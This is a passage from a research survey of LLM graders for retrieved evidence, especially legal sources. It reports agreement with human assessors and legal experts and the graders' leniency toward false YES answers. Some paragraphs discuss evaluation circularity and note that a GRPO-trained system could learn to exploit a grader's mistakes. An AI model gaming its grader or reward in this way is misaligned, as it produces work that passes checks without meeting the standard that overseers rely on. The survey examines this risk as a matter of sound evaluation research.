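| C | 80% | 92% | 84% |

The grader ranks the systems perfectly, so tau is 1. But it is nearly useless as a filter, because it keeps 79% of system A's passages and three-quarters of those do not support the answer.

The ranking stays the same because the share marked YES is 0.75 + 0.21 × the true share, which rises with the true share. The slope, 0.21, is Youden's J. A low slope shrinks the measured gaps between systems, so it takes more questions to tell them apart. With 100 questions per system, the true gap between B and C is nearly five standard errors, but the measured gap is only about 1.4.

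The formula also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate for every system. Suppose only 40% of system D's passages support the answer, but the rest look so much like supporting passages that the grader accepts 95% of them. The grader then marks 95% of D's passages YES and ranks D first, when it should be third. This could happen if a system's developers used the same grader, or a similar one, to choose its passages.

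Scores can likewise correlate strongly even when agreement on single items is weaker. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 models with human experts on 1,994 answers that had reference answers. Of the 36 models whose scores correlated strongly with the experts' scores, nine failed a further test of whether they agreed with individual experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

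### Can LLM labels replace human ones?

The dispute about replacing human assessors began with relevance grading. UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of a method Microsoft uses to grade Bing's search results, uses GPT-4o to grade passages from 0 to 3. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) used it to grade 77 submissions to the 2024 track's search task and compared its grades with NIST's on 27 questions. For a standard score based on the top 20 results, tau was 0.890. They concluded that UMBRELA's grades can replace fully manual ones for measuring how well systems perform overall.

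They also tested two cheaper uses of assessors. In one, UMBRELA first discarded the passages it considered irrelevant, which left assessors about 40% fewer to grade. In the other, assessors also saw UMBRELA's grades for the remaining passages. Neither brought UMBRELA's ranking of systems closer to the one based on human grades, so they saw no obvious benefit in paying for human help. It is unknown how many relevant passages UMBRELA discarded, because the assessors never saw them.

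UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors, consistent with the overrating found in controlled experiments. It gave its top grade to 384 passages that assessors placed one grade lower, compared with 263 that both placed at the top. Agreement was much weaker on individual questions. When Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues ranked the systems separately for each question, tau averaged 0.553, meaning that about 22% of system pairs swapped order. This lower figure is more relevant to a GRPO reward, because mistakes on one question cannot average out over the others before they affect training.

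Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reject the conclusion. Their first objection is that bad systems are easy to spot, which raises tau. Among the 20 best systems, tau fell to 0.51 and about 24% of pairs changed places. Researchers who claim an improvement usually need to compare systems at this level. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of these swaps could be noise because there were only 27 questions. Nobody measured how often two human assessors would have swapped the same pairs.

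Their second objection is that the evaluation can be circular. A grader and a ranking system both predict whether a passage is relevant, so a team can build the grader into its system. Clarke's university team did this deliberately. It pooled the results of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade and compare the passages, and submitted them in the resulting order. The submission ranked 5th under UMBRELA's grades and 28th under human grades.

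Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team doing something similar. They reordered each system's results by UMBRELA's grades and scored the new rankings twice, once with the same grades and once with human ones. Tau fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and to −0.40 among the top five, though that last figure rests on only ten pairs of systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human ones.

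The reordering also improved the systems according to the human grades, so UMBRELA is useful as a component. But developers shouldn't also rely on it to evaluate systems that contain it. Legal-R1 already uses Qwen3-8B as both reward grader and filter. If Qwen3-8B also evaluated that system's evidence, the result would partly measure how well the system had learned to produce evidence that Qwen3-8B grades highly.

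### Do graders favour systems like themselves?

This kind of inflation may not require direct copying. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) compared search systems built on language models with artificial rankings made from the human grades. One of these rankings put the passages in the best possible order, and the others contained deliberate mistakes.

On a TREC collection from 2019, the best artificial ranking scored 0.892 with human grades and the best LLM-based system scored 0.747. With grades from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best artificial ranking scored 0.864 and the best LLM-based system scored 0.947. That system used another Gemini model, but a system built on T5, a much older model, also beat the artificial ranking, with 0.916. Balog and colleagues take this as clear evidence that LLM graders favour LLM-based systems.

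The comparison behind this striking reversal disadvantages the LLM grader, because the artificial ranking is perfect only according to the people whose grades produced it. A second group of people would also give it a lower score, so part of the reversal could be ordinary disagreement about relevance. Regrading the same rankings with new human assessors would show how much of the reversal that disagreement doesn't explain.

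The same experiments show that item-level agreement doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.46 with the human assessors on grades reduced to relevant or not relevant, higher than GPT-4o's 0.33 on three levels of support, but its tau across all the systems was only 0.08. Tau was 0.60 when Balog and colleagues included only the artificial rankings, so it can depend as much on which systems a study includes as on the grader.

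The study found no sign that its grader, Gemini 1.5 Pro, preferred text written by a language model. When Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote 4,000 passages, the grader gave the new versions slightly lower grades, if anything. For a legal grader that reads original statutes and cases, how the passages were selected may therefore be a greater worry than their style.

### Validation that expires

A well-tested grader can become unreliable when the systems it evaluates change. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz describes a "co-adaptation spiral" in which researchers validate a grader on existing systems, and developers then build similar graders into new systems because they work. The new systems produce results that the original grader judges poorly, so the old validation no longer applies even though the grader has not changed.

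Dietz sets four conditions for trusting a grader:

- The system being graded should not share its model family, prompts or training signals.
- The grader should answer narrow questions that people can inspect, instead of giving one overall score.
- People should supply material that a model could not guess, such as a list of the facts a good answer needs.
- People should check the grader again in each round of evaluation, on current systems.

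This argument is about where the field is heading and does not measure how quickly validation becomes outdated. The simulation by Clarke and Dietz supports the mechanism, but it tested an extreme case in which every system adopted the grader at once.

*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for repeatedly checking LLM graders against human assessments. It contains nearly 16,000 answers from systems in three TREC 2025 tracks. Teams submit graders that score the answers before the human assessments become public, and the benchmark then compares the graders' scores with those assessments, both by item and by system. New tracks will supply new systems and human assessments.

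On the RAG Track, UMBRELA had a tau of 0.49 with one model and 0.51 with another, while a simple formula based on matching words and length had 0.26. On a track about judging the credibility of news, the formula had a tau of 0.53, higher than UMBRELA with either model (0.40 and 0.43). These figures are not directly comparable with UMBRELA's earlier 0.890, because UMBRELA was now grading whole answers instead of single passages.

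Farzi and colleagues also tested a YES/NO citation grader, the closest of their graders to a legal support grader. Llama 3.1 70B decided whether each cited document supported the sentence that cited it. The resulting ranking of systems correlated with the official ranking at a tau of 0.465. The official scores also came from a model, Llama 3.3 70B, so this result doesn't measure agreement with people. It suggests that changing the model version and the way of combining verdicts can reorder about a quarter of the pairs of systems.

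### Grading whether the evidence is sufficient

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested graders of sufficiency, which they call "autoraters". They define retrieved evidence as sufficient if it gives the information needed for a definite and plausible answer, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The grader may combine facts from several passages but may not fill in missing links.

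The autorater works without a reference answer, so developers can use it in a working system. But it can rate evidence as sufficient even if the answer the evidence gives is wrong. In the jury example, the English passage would probably pass, because it gives a plausible answer to a question that names no jurisdiction. A repealed statute could pass for the same reason. A support grader with an up-to-date reference answer might reject the statute, at least if the repeal changed the answer.

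Joren and colleagues tested several methods on 115 deliberately difficult, human-labelled examples. Given instructions and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 93%, with precision and a true positive rate of 93.5% each. These figures imply that it accepted 58 of 62 sufficient sets and rejected 49 of 53 insufficient ones, a true negative rate of about 92%. This is far better than GPT-4o's result on support at TREC, but with only 53 insufficient sets, the 95% confidence interval for the true negative rate is roughly 82% to 97%. None of the examples came from a legal dataset.

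Accuracy also depended on the grader's design. Without the worked example, Gemini's accuracy fell to 87%. A smaller model, FLAMe, could not process long evidence in one pass, so Joren and colleagues split the text into chunks and accepted the whole set if any chunk was sufficient. FLAMe found as many sufficient sets as Gemini but wrongly accepted ten insufficient ones, compared with Gemini's four. This method would also fail on the legal blacklist question if its three articles fell into different chunks.

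A third method did receive the reference answer and checked whether the evidence entailed it. It wrongly accepted only three sets but rejected 17 of the 62 sufficient ones. Some of those rejections may be correct judgments of support, because evidence can be sufficient for a plausible answer other than the reference. Results for sufficiency and support are therefore not interchangeable, even on the same examples.

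Checking whether a system answered correctly cannot replace an autorater, because models can answer correctly even when the evidence is insufficient. In the study by Joren and colleagues, leading models did so in 35% to 62% of such cases.

The 93% accuracy also may not carry over to another model or task. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) reuses the published instructions with GPT-6 Luna and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and there is no reason to expect the same accuracy from both. *SkillPager* (2026), which selects parts of instruction documents for AI agents, had its own sufficiency grader judge each case three times. The majority verdict matched human labels on 82% of 96 cases, with a kappa of 0.65. It matched them on 85% of cases when the three verdicts were unanimous and 79% when they were split, so repeating the question did little to identify the mistakes.

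A low kappa can be misleading. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) tests whether sufficiency graders too readily accept passages that are merely on topic. As search systems improved and more of the evidence became sufficient, kappa between different sets of labels fell, but raw agreement and Gwet's AC1 did not. AC1 also corrects for chance but is less sensitive to the base rate. The study also found evidence that contained a near-verbatim copy of a gold passage under a different identifier, so a test that accepts only the original gold passage would make a grader look more lenient than it is.

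## LLM verdicts on legal sources compared with legal experts

TREC's assessors graded sources for everyday questions, where careful reading is usually enough. A legal grader has to match people who know which facts and authorities matter in law. Because those experts often disagree, the fairest test is to compare how often the grader agrees with them to how often they agree with one another.

### How far legal experts agree

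Legal training affects how people judge whether a case is relevant. Suppose a lawyer wants to find cases similar to one where the defendant used a stolen credit card. Under Chinese legal rules, a theft case is more relevant than a credit card fraud case, even though the fraud case sounds closer. The example comes from a laboratory study in which 72 people judged the relevance of Chinese criminal cases and highlighted the words they paid attention to. Some specialised in criminal law, some in other areas of law, and some had no legal training. Those without legal training agreed less about which parts of the original case mattered. They also paid more attention to sections on the parties and the procedural history, which rarely describe what happened.

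The researchers then compared the highlights with the words that search models weighted most heavily. Those words matched the highlights of people without legal training more closely than those of the law-trained participants. The search models were keyword formulas and BERT, an early language model, so the result may not hold for the much larger models now used as graders.

Experts agree only moderately, even after training. For *LeCaRDv2* (2023), a dataset for testing searches for similar Chinese cases, 41 criminal-law specialists who had passed the national bar exam compared pairs of cases. Their kappa for overall relevance was 0.519, and the dataset uses the average of three experts' labels. Each expert earned $6.60 for comparing one case with 30 others, or 22 cents per comparison, which may have discouraged slow reading. *High Recall, Small Data* notes that lawyers tend to agree strongly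 about a source's authority. Overall relevance also depends on how similar the facts are, which leaves more room for disagreement.

More figures come from litigation document review, in which reviewers mark each of a company's emails and records as relevant or not relevant to a formal request in a lawsuit or government investigation. Wang (2011), in *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users' Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery*, had four law students and four library science students judge the same 400 documents. The law students were in their second or third year and had worked in law firms or attorneys' offices. Half of the documents were officially labeled relevant.

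The law students and the library science students both recognised 65% of the relevant documents, but the law students correctly rejected 88% of the irrelevant ones and the library science students 82%. With half of the documents relevant, the law students' rates correspond to a kappa of about 0.53 with the official labels. Unlike many LLM graders, the law students rejected relevant documents more often than they accepted irrelevant ones.

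The documents were harder than usual, because a senior lawyer had changed the official labels of about a quarter of them on appeal. On the two topics with the most relabeled documents, kappa between pairs of students ranged from −0.02 to 0.55 for those documents and from 0.26 to 0.80 for the rest. Individual results also varied widely, with one law student finding 26% of the relevant documents on the hardest topic and another finding 88% on the easiest.

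Professional reviewers do not agree much more often. In a study by Roitblat and colleagues, cited by Wang, two professional teams reviewed 5,000 documents from a US government investigation of a telecoms merger and agreed on 70% of them. In TREC's legal track, senior lawyers reversed 79% of the appealed labels in 2008 and 91% in 2009. Research teams presumably appealed the labels they thought were wrong, so these figures greatly overstate the general error rate. But they still suggest that one qualified person's first reading is an unreliable standard for testing a grader.

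People have some idea of when they are likely to be wrong. The students in Wang's study were significantly less accurate on the documents they marked as difficult. By contrast, the small models that Yu and colleagues tested on web searches were almost as confident in their false YES answers as in their true ones.

### Teaching a grader to compare cases

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Relevance Judgments in Legal Case Retrieval*, Ma, Chu and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe is the first automatic method for judging whether one legal case is relevant to another. They tested it on LeCaRD, the predecessor of LeCaRDv2. LeCaRD has 107 query cases with 100 candidate cases each, all of them criminal cases published by China's Supreme People's Court.

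LeCaRD distinguishes material facts, which describe what happened, from legal facts, which are the legal evaluation of those events. If one man invents a pretext to beat another, the pretext and the injury are material facts. The conclusions that the beating was an arbitrary assault and that it disturbed social order are legal facts. A pair of cases scores 0 if neither kind of fact matches, 1 if only the material facts match, 2 if only the legal facts match and 3 if both do.

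The method copies the way a human expert would work:

1. Legal professionals write worked examples, based on 40 query cases, that show how to identify and compare both kinds of fact.
2. For each new case, a keyword search finds the most similar examples and adds them to the prompt.
3. GPT-3.5 extracts the material facts from the case, then works out the legal facts from them.
4. GPT-3.5 compares the material facts of the two cases, then their legal facts.

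Without this guidance, the model sometimes judged two thefts unrelated because one person had stolen a car and the other a wallet. A lawyer would be unlikely to give this false NO, because lawyers know which differences to ignore.

Ma and colleagues measured agreement with LeCaRD's human labels, then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version of the method | Kappa, material facts | Kappa, legal facts |
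|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Random examples instead of similar ones | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| No guidance on comparing facts | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| No guidance on extracting facts | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| No guidance on either | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The instructions and examples raised the same model's agreement from poor to fairly good. This is strong evidence that expert guidance can help a legal grader, at least one as weak as GPT-3.5. A current model might need less help.

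The full method's kappas are higher than the 0.519 that experts reached with one another on LeCaRDv2, but this does not mean that GPT-3.5 outperformed the experts. The two datasets contain different cases, and GPT-3.5 judged each kind of fact separately, which may be easier than judging overall relevance.

The worked examples came from 40 of LeCaRD's 107 query cases, and Ma and colleagues do not report excluding those cases when they measured agreement. If they kept them in, the keyword search could have given GPT-3.5 an expert's analysis of the case it was grading. Losing this advantage could then explain part of the drop in the ablation.

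Ma and colleagues also used the method to improve a smaller model, Qwen2-7B, by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of GPT-3.5's judgments, including the reasoning behind them. Its kappa rose from 0.29 to 0.60 on material facts and from 0.44 to 0.69 on legal facts.

The researchers then trained a search model on each grader's labels, a rare test of how a legal grader's accuracy affects the resulting system. The search score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how well the model places relevant cases near the top of its results. Without any grader's labels, the model scored 0.882.

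| Grader that supplied 20,000 labels | Grader's kappa, legal facts | Search score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.41 | 0.904 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.44 | 0.916 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 0.63 | 0.924 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.67 | 0.931 |
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.933 |

Even the worst grader's labels helped, and labels from better graders produced better search models. This fits the finding from maths and coding tasks that training can tolerate many errors. However, the test set was a tenth of LeCaRD, or about 11 query cases, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The search model also learned from a fixed set of labels, so it could not discover and exploit a grader's mistakes, whereas a system trained with GRPO could.

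### Grading search results for lawyers

Lawyers more often search with a question or a few keywords than with a whole case. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) tested graders for this kind of search at Bloomberg Law, a commercial legal research service. Six models rated each passage's relevance to a query from 1 to 4, and the researchers compared these ratings with human ones. They mention "human expert rankings" but do not say how many people rated the passages or whether they were lawyers.

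The table shows four of the measures they used. Spearman's correlation measures how similarly the grader and the humans rank passages. Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC2 measure agreement beyond chance, and the version of AC2 shown here penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones.

| Grader | Same rating as humans | Spearman's correlation | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
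| GPT-4o | 56% | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 42% | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40% | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 40% | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 30% | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 70B | 26% | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

GPT-4o did best on every measure. Llama 2 70B gave the same rating as the humans only 26% of the time, about what random guessing would achieve on a four-point scale, but its ratings had the second-highest correlation with theirs. It seems to have ranked the passages in roughly the right order but used the scale differently. Its ratings may have been too high or too low, but Pradhan and colleagues do not report which. A developer could use such a grader to rank passages, but would have to reset its threshold before using it to filter them.

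Pradhan and colleagues recommend AC2 when most ratings fall into one category, because kappa and alpha can then be low even when the raters almost always agree. The published agreement figures do not show this problem. They are for search relevance, where GPT-4o's alpha was a respectable 0.70, whereas the study's most lopsided ratings were for hallucinations in written answers. AC2 also would not reveal a lenient grader, because it does not distinguish false YESes from false NOs.

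For *NormasTCU*, Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues (2026) collected 14,469 legal documents from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, which oversees public spending, and 46 queries based on frequent searches at the court. Four of the court's auditors, who help curate these documents, independently graded 812 query-document pairs as "irrelevant", "partially relevant" or "relevant". A "relevant" document had to answer the query directly and give the user enough information, so this grade is closer to a measure of sufficiency than of shared topic.

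The auditors who judged each pair agreed unanimously on 54% of pairs. On 18%, at least one chose "irrelevant" and another chose "relevant". Some of these disputes were about what the user wanted. For example, a search for "rules of procedure" could mean the court's own rules or those of its training institute, and auditors could reasonably disagree about whether later amendments count. A reference answer would settle some of these questions, so experts might agree more often about support than about relevance.

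DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4 (a model built for Brazilian Portuguese) then graded the same pairs. Fernandes and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a two-step disagreement more than a one-step one.

| Who was compared | Range of weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Auditors with one another | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Graders with auditors | 0.32 to 0.53 |
| Graders with one another | 0.63 to 0.91 |

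Even the two auditors who agreed least with each other agreed more than any grader did with any auditor. The graders agreed with one another much more than with the auditors, although agreement was highest between graders that used the same model with different prompts. Using a second model to check the first would therefore miss many errors that an auditor would catch.

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the pairs on which the auditors were unanimous, because human disagreement cannot explain an error on those pairs. The table gives the results for the simpler of two prompts.

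| Grader | Unanimously irrelevant pairs graded too high (of 360) | Unanimously relevant pairs graded too low (of 66) | Share of all pairs graded "relevant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23% | 29% | 19% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 15% | 33% |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 38% | 14% | 42% |

GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4 were clearly lenient, but DeepSeek-V3.2 was not, at least on these pairs. It was slightly more likely to underrate a relevant document than to overrate an irrelevant one. It still overrated 82 documents and underrated only 19, because many more of the documents were irrelevant than relevant.

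A developer who needs a YES or NO can choose which grades count as YES. If both "partially relevant" and "relevant" count, the first column of figures gives the false YES rates for the unanimous pairs. If only "relevant" counts, DeepSeek-V3.2 labels 19% of all pairs YES, the same share as the auditors' averaged grades. This removes its surplus of YESes, but the documents it labels YES may not be the ones the auditors would. GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4 would still label too many pairs YES.

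The second prompt asked each model to justify its grade briefly before giving it. This made little difference to leniency, and two of the three models became slightly more lenient. Longer or more careful reasoning might make the models stricter.

Fernandes and colleagues also used the grades to rank 15 search systems. The graders' rankings were often very close to the auditors' on measures that reward a system for putting relevant documents near the top, with tau as high as 0.94. Agreement was lower on the share of relevant documents in the top ten, where tau ranged from 0.79 to 0.87. The second result is more relevant to a filter, which depends on a similar count of good and bad documents. Eight of the 15 systems were versions of the same keyword search, so the comparison covers less variety than the number of systems suggests.

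These results are more trustworthy because the auditors were independent of the graders. For JurisTCU, an earlier collection from the same court, an expert reviewed scores that a language model had already assigned and fully agreed with them. The JurisTCU paper acknowledges that showing the expert the scores could cause confirmation bias. In the TREC support study, assessors agreed with GPT-4o more often when they could see its labels.

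### Grading support and sufficiency

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) asked directly about support and sufficiency, using cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The title refers to experts disagreeing with software, not with each other.

The researchers trained a model to predict whether the court would find a violation of human rights. They then used two software methods to pick out the text that seemed to drive each prediction. A legal expert, reading only the facts of each case, picked out the passages that supported finding a violation. This produced three sets of extracts for each of ten cases.

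A second legal expert, who did not know the cases, read only the extracts. For each set, the expert judged whether the extracts together supported the finding of a violation and whether they were sufficient to infer that one had occurred. A team of four legal experts had developed the guidelines over 12 pilot decisions.

Three open-weight models answered the same two questions, first without examples and then with examples of the second expert's verdicts on other cases. The table shows each model's agreement with that expert, measured by kappa.

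| Grader | Sufficiency, no examples | Sufficiency, with examples | Support, no examples | Support, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.23 | 0.15 |

These figures are very uncertain because they come from only 30 sets. The best result, 0.40, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.71, which ranges from almost no agreement beyond chance to substantial agreement. The best result on support, 0.29, has an interval of −0.04 to 0.60. Namazov and colleagues conclude that open-weight models are not yet reliable enough for this kind of grading. The evidence supports that conclusion for these three models, but all three date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones could do much better.

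The wording of the support prompt may also have lowered agreement. The expert judged whether the extracts supported finding a violation, while the models judged whether they supported "the claim that the ARTICLE applies to the CASE", with support defined as a connection between the two. Extracts about a family dispute could show that the right to family life is at stake without suggesting that anyone violated it. The models were therefore judging something closer to relevance, and could be expected to answer YES more often than the expert even if they made no mistakes. The sufficiency prompt asked about a violation, and the best kappa was higher for that prompt.

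The bad extracts were also unusually easy to recognise. At least 16 of the 30 sets failed both tests, often because the software had chosen fragments such as "stated that, based". In one case almost all the extracts were fragments like this, and every model agreed with the expert that they did not support a violation. A legal search engine returns complete passages on the right topic, which are much harder to reject when they don't support the answer. Even a high kappa on these extracts would have been weak evidence that the models can reject such hard negatives.

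Examples did not reliably improve agreement with the expert. They made the models agree more with one another on sufficiency, but not consistently on support. With reworded versions of the expert's explanations as examples, Mixtral and Gemma reached a kappa of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency, but their kappas with the expert were only 0.19 and 0.21. As in the Brazilian study, agreement between models was a poor predictor of agreement with a person.

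Only one expert judged the 30 sets, so how well two experts would have agreed on them is unknown. In a training exercise on other cases, the legal experts judged whether individual extracts supported a violation. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.73 for one software method and 0.53 for the other. Experts therefore seem to agree about as well on support as on relevance, though the exercise covered only five cases.

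### Matching cited law to an answer

*CitaLaw* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to grading legal sources, because its grader checks whether a cited law or case supports a written answer. The check is based on the legal syllogism, a standard form of legal argument that applies a rule (the major premise) to the facts of a case (the minor premise) to reach a legal decision (the conclusion).

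For a cited case, Qwen2 first extracts the circumstances, the illegal acts and the legal decision from both the case and the sentence that cites it. DISC-LawLLM, a model trained on Chinese law, then estimates how likely each part of the case is to entail the matching part of the sentence. Separate scores could show that a case has similar facts but a different outcome, which a single YES or NO would hide. For a cited statute, the grader compares the whole article with the sentence.

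Four law graduate students, all with practical experience and more than five years of legal study, checked the method. Two checked the first stage by sorting the clauses of texts from 100 questions into three classes. Qwen2's agreement with them, measured by kappa, was 0.79. The other two checked the second stage on 50 questions written for legal practitioners, rating from 1 to 5 how fully each citation entailed the matching part of the answer. DISC-LawLLM's kappa with them was 0.69.

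These are among the highest kappas for any legal grader discussed so far, but the second, 0.69, is hard to interpret. To compare the model's probabilities with the students' ratings, Zhang and colleagues multiplied each probability by five and rounded. A probability below 0.1 becomes 0, which is not on the students' scale, and they don't explain how they handled this. They also don't report how often the two students agreed with each other or how many citations received low ratings. Without those figures, we can't tell whether the kappa reflects good detection of unsupported answers or mostly easy cases.

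The students' check of the second stage also covered only the practitioners' questions, although it was most needed on the questions from laypeople. When Zhang and colleagues compared DISC-LawLLM with three other legal models as graders, the four models' scores were fairly close on the practitioners' questions but differed much more on the laypeople's.

Another result raises the possibility that the grader is lenient. Llama 3 answered the practitioners' questions twice, once from memory and once with the retrieved law and cases in its prompt. The system attached cited cases to both sets of answers by looking for similar text, and the grader scored how well those cases supported the answers.

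| Part of the argument | Support score, answers from memory | Support score, answers with sources in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | 67.0 | 68.2 |
| Illegal acts | 68.8 | 67.9 |
| Legal decision | 65.5 | 67.7 |

The scores are almost the same, although in the first set the model had not seen the cases it appeared to cite. The text search may have found cases that support those answers, or the grader may give similar scores to any case on the right topic. Scoring the same answers against cases with similar facts but different outcomes would distinguish these explanations.

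### What the expert comparisons leave unmeasured

The table compares the five studies on what a reader needs to know to judge a grader's errors.

| Study | Experts | Items | Share of negatives | False YES and false NO rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Number not stated | Top 30 candidates for each query case, and a sample of 400 pairs | Not stated | Shown only as heatmaps of the 400 pairs |
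| Pradhan and colleagues | Number and qualifications not stated | Not stated for the agreement figures | Not stated | Not recoverable |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four graduate students in law, two for each stage | 100 questions for extraction, 50 for support | Not stated | Not recoverable |
| Namazov and colleagues | One legal expert | 30 sets of extracts | At least 53% failed both tests | Not recoverable from the kappas |
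| Fernandes and colleagues | Four auditors who curate the documents | 812 pairs | 63% of individual judgments | Partly recoverable from the published results, and fully from the released labels |

None of these studies had lawyers check a grader's verdict that retrieved law supports a reference answer. Fernandes and colleagues provide usable error rates, but for relevance to a search query. Namazov and colleagues asked about support for a known outcome, but the evidence was the facts of a case rather than the law. The experts who checked Chen and colleagues' sentencing reward also compared claims with facts rather than law. Zhang and colleagues tested legal sources, but against answers that a model had just written. These studies therefore don't provide the true positive and true negative rates a developer would need to predict how a legal support grader will perform as a filter or a reward.

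## LLM grades of legal answers compared with lawyers' grades

Few studies have asked lawyers to check an LLM's verdicts on retrieved law. Many more have compared LLM and human grades of written legal answers, such as exam essays and replies to members of the public. Like a grader of retrieved evidence, an answer grader compares a legal text with a reference answer and has to notice when the text omits a condition, confuses two legal concepts or reaches a different conclusion. In the jury example, the passage without the exception does not support the reference answer, and a careful examiner would take marks off a student's exam answer for the same omission.

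But an answer, unlike a source, doesn't have to be a legal authority. A student who wrote out the English passage without naming the country could get full marks because the answer matches the reference, but a Victorian lawyer could not rely on the passage as authority. Answer grading therefore leaves out most of the checks on jurisdiction, legal force and date that make support hard to judge. A model could grade answers well and still accept the wrong sources, though one that grades answers badly will probably grade evidence badly too.

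*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) reviews this work up to October 2026. Nagl finds that a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain, brings LLM grades closer to human ones more than anything else does, provided that it is specific to the task. Studies compare graders with different human standards, so readers can't rank the published figures directly. Researchers have hardly tested how graders treat defensible answers that differ from the reference. Nagl develops rubric-based graders and acknowledges that this could bias the review towards them.

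### How much human graders disagree

In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement. The average of all 17 grades had a reliability of 0.96, because individual quirks mostly cancel out.

Grades on German exams show a similar spread. Hufeld had 23 graders mark 15 beginners' exams with a model solution but no marking scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by 6.47 points on average, on an 18-point scale where 4 is enough to pass. *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), reports that only 42% of grades were within one point of the average for that exam. A marking scheme reduces the spread, which in another German mock exam was 5.25 points in a group of graders without a scheme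 and 2.94 in a group with one.

Drozdov and colleagues had LLM graders check answers to legal research questions against yes-or-no criteria. The graders agreed with the majority verdict of three attorneys at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, while the attorneys agreed with one another at 0.64. Nagl points out that these figures are not directly comparable. A majority verdict is a more stable standard than one attorney's, so the graders may be no better than a fourth attorney would have been.

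Human grades are sometimes too poor to serve as a standard. In *BRIEFME*, Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to rate headings from briefs, the written arguments that lawyers submit to a court. The experts showed little agreement, some gave reasons unrelated to the heading, and the researchers suspected that some had used AI. One qualified member of the team then reviewed the experts' ratings and those of an LLM grader, and the team concluded that the LLM was more reliable. That may be right, but the conclusion depends on a single reviewer from the team that built the grader.

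### What a task-specific rubric adds

The best evidence that rubrics help comes from giving the same model different amounts of guidance. Al Zubaer and colleagues had GPT-5 grade German student exams. Without a sample solution or marking scheme, its weighted kappa with human graders was 0.31 on criminal law and 0.58 on public law. With both, kappa rose to 0.60 and 0.91. The marking scheme helped more than the sample solution. Cope and colleagues found a smaller gain on four American law school finals, where GPT-5's correlation with the professor's grades ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 with a plain prompt and from 0.78 to 0.93 with a rubric.

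The same sample solutions and marking schemes that produced this gain lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, and only 16 of the German exams were in public law. A grader can also be far too lenient even with a rubric. Karp and colleagues gave a grader the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for a Polish procurement exam. It gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the exam committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

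An answer can earn points for many correct details and still get the decisive issue wrong. Similarly, a support grader that estimates how much of the reference answer a text covers can give a high score to a text that lacks an essential part. Asking about each essential part separately makes a missing one harder to overlook.

### Korean lawyers and the issues in a judgment

In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2026) compared an LLM's grades on separate questions with those of practising lawyers. Their dataset, LEGIT, contains 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments. A model reads the facts of a case, predicts the court's order and gives its reasoning. For each issue in the real judgment, a grader then checks whether the model's reasoning covers the issue and reaches the court's conclusion.

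In one case, an insured man died with a rice cake in his mouth, and his beneficiaries claimed on an accident policy. The court accepted that the death was sudden and fortuitous but not that choking had caused it, so it dismissed the claim. A model that predicts the dismissal without discussing the cause of death gets the outcome right but misses the issue that decided the case.

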